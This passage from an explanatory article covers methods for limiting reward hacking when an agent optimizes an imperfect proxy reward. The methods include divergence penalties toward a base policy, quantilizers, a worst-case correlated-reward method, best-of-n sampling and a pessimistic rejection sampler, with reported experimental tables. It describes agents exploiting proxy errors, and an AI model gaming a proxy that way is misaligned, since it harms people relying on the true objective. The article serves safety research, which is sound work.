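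| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment. Comparing how often the trained and base policies visit each state, instead of which actions they choose there, helped in all four environments where the two methods differ, most of all in the diabetes simulation. Replacing KL with χ² made less difference. For the chat model, the gain was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, gave the best result from training on the proxy, −10.24, but this was still far below the result of training on the true reward.

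Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward can't do this, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning. Penalties that used χ² or compared visits worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, which makes the problem less serious.

The results support keeping an agent near a trusted policy. But the experiments did not test a quantilizer, so they don't show whether capping the highest ratio would work better or worse than penalizing the average.

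### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is looser than the exact worst case that Liu and colleagues plan against, and the difference affects what an agent does. In the trading example with r = 0.7, an agent using the older objective picks E about 15% of the time, and its worst true gain is 0.77 standard deviations. With the exact worst case, it picks E 8% of the time, and its worst true gain is 0.89 standard deviations.

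Liu and colleagues describe their maximin problem as standard in DRO but underexplored in reinforcement learning. They fix the mean and variance of the unknown reward, much as Scarf did for demand, and also fix the correlation. They solve the problem with duality methods that they credit to Delage and Ye and to Goh and Sim. They also cite the founding papers on robust MDPs. They don't cite Taylor, although the method they improve on comes from a paper that cites Taylor.

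They used the same five environments. The table compares worst-case scores in four of them, at the value of r they chose for their own method.

| Environment | r | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −51,300 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −292,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | −255 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −9.2 | −1.4 |

These gaps probably exaggerate the advantage. To match the two methods at each r, Liu and colleagues had to restrict the older method to a narrow range of penalty strengths, and they note that it would need a broader search in practice.

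A more basic problem is that every trained agent had a worse guarantee than plain imitation of the base policy. The base policy scores zero, because every reward in the set averages zero under it, and all the trained agents scored below zero. An exact solution to the new method's objective would score at least zero, since the agent has the option of imitating the base policy. Training therefore fell well short of the best solution.

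The two methods performed about equally on the true reward when the older one had its usual tuning. The new method did better in the pandemic and diabetes simulations. The older one did better in traffic (−666 against −750), in the tomato gridworld (9.10 against 8.24), and on the chat model (16.51 against 16.32). The new method beat the base policy in every test. A designer who adopts it to protect against the worst case may therefore give up some true reward.

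In theory, both methods rule out actions that the base policy never takes. But the agent doesn't know the probability ratios, so a second neural network, the discriminator, estimates them by learning to tell the agent's behavior from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained the discriminator too little. It underestimated large ratios, and agents still visited places where the base policy never went.

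Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for much longer. In the tomato gridworld at r = 0.4, the older method spent about 0.15% of its time on combinations of state and action that were absent from 1,000 sampled runs of the base policy. The new method spent about 0.001%. The worst-case scores exclude these visits. If the worst reward for these combinations were −10,000, including the visits would lower the older method's score by another 15 points and the new method's by 0.1. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the discriminator found no such visits, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have failed to recognize them.

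The designers must also choose r, and a wrong choice can make the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the tomato gridworld, the new method's true reward was 8.24 with r set to 0.4 and 0.16 with r set to 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling a sample of the base policy's behavior with the true reward and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation. As with the cost budget, this works only if reviewers can recognize the harms that the proxy leaves out.

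### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can avoid estimating ratios for a language model by drawing n answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score, a very common method called best-of-n sampling. As with the best of five sampled trades, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, so the quantilizer's cost bound holds with n in place of 1/q.

The agent's choices only approximate a quantilizer's. In the trading example with n = 5, the agent picks A 3% of the time, B 30%, C 45%, D 18% and E 5%. All five draws miss the top fifth of human trades about a third of the time.

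Drawing more answers fixes this but raises the chance of picking E. The cost budget in the table is again 0.3.

| n | Chance of picking E (%) | Expected proxy utility | Highest probability ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 11.1 | 18.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 16.3 | 63.4 | −2.7 |

The best setting is n = 8, which guarantees 6.6. The 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 7.5.

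Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same rise and fall in language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the base model's answers, is at most ε². This is the limit on squared costs from the comparison of imaginary adversaries, where the loss depends on the average probability ratio instead of the highest. Best-of-n keeps every ratio at or below n, so the average is also at most n, and the expected error is at most ε × √n. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws it is 1, the whole range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

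More draws also make the sample more likely to contain a good answer. The shortfall from missing one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the best n balances the two effects. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best n, regret in hard cases shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has regret proportional to ε. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the regret of best-of-n would fall by a factor of only 100. The best n is also hard to find because it can differ from prompt to prompt.

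Best-of-n does much better when the policy it has to match never makes any answer much more likely than the base model does. If that policy makes answers at most R times as likely, drawing somewhat more than R answers brings the regret close to √R × ε. For a q-quantilizer, R is 1/q, so best-of-n can come close to a quantilizer's true reward, though it needs some extra draws and has a looser cap on how much more likely an answer can become.

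### A sampler that stops gaining from errors

In best-of-n, n controls both the amount of computation and the risk from errors in the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which draws answers from the base model and rejects those that score below a cutoff. It accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds the cutoff. A satisficer would accept every answer that meets the cutoff, so it matches a quantilizer.

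With a cutoff of 2, the trading agent always accepts E, accepts D 44% of the time, C 33% and B 17%, and never accepts A. It needs about 7.8 draws on average. Its choices have the same distribution as those of the linear rule that Liu and colleagues' method gives at r = 0.7. Both methods penalize χ².

Designers set a penalty strength, which determines the cutoff. The number of draws affects only how closely the agent follows the intended distribution, so extra computation can't make the agent exceed the risk level the designers chose. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right penalty the regret is proportional to ε, which is the best possible. A KL penalty would need far more draws, because its highest ratio can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

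The sampler's advantage over a quantilizer depends on the limit on squared errors. With a cutoff of about 4.5, the sampler has the same average ratio as the 0.2-quantilizer, 5, and so the same bound on its loss when squared errors are limited. Its expected proxy utility is higher, 9.8 compared with 9, but it picks E 15% of the time instead of 5%. If the designers can limit only the plain average of the hidden cost, to 0.3, the sampler's guaranteed value is 5.3, compared with 7.5 for the quantilizer.

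Huang and colleagues compared their sampler with best-of-n on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general exam (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws per question. Each cell lists the sampler's result first and best-of-n's second.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
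|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers than the base model on two of the three tests. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, while the score from the reward model kept rising. The new sampler's accuracy rose and then leveled off.

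The two methods were closer with better reward models, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the new sampler, because the researchers used its best penalty strength but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Using fewer draws could have avoided some of the damage.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because these tests mark each answer only as right or wrong. An ideal policy would then give only correct answers and could raise the probability of all of them by the same factor, as a quantilizer does. Its highest and average ratios would be equal, and best-of-n works well in that case. They expect a larger gap when graders check the reasoning in a proof as well as the final answer.
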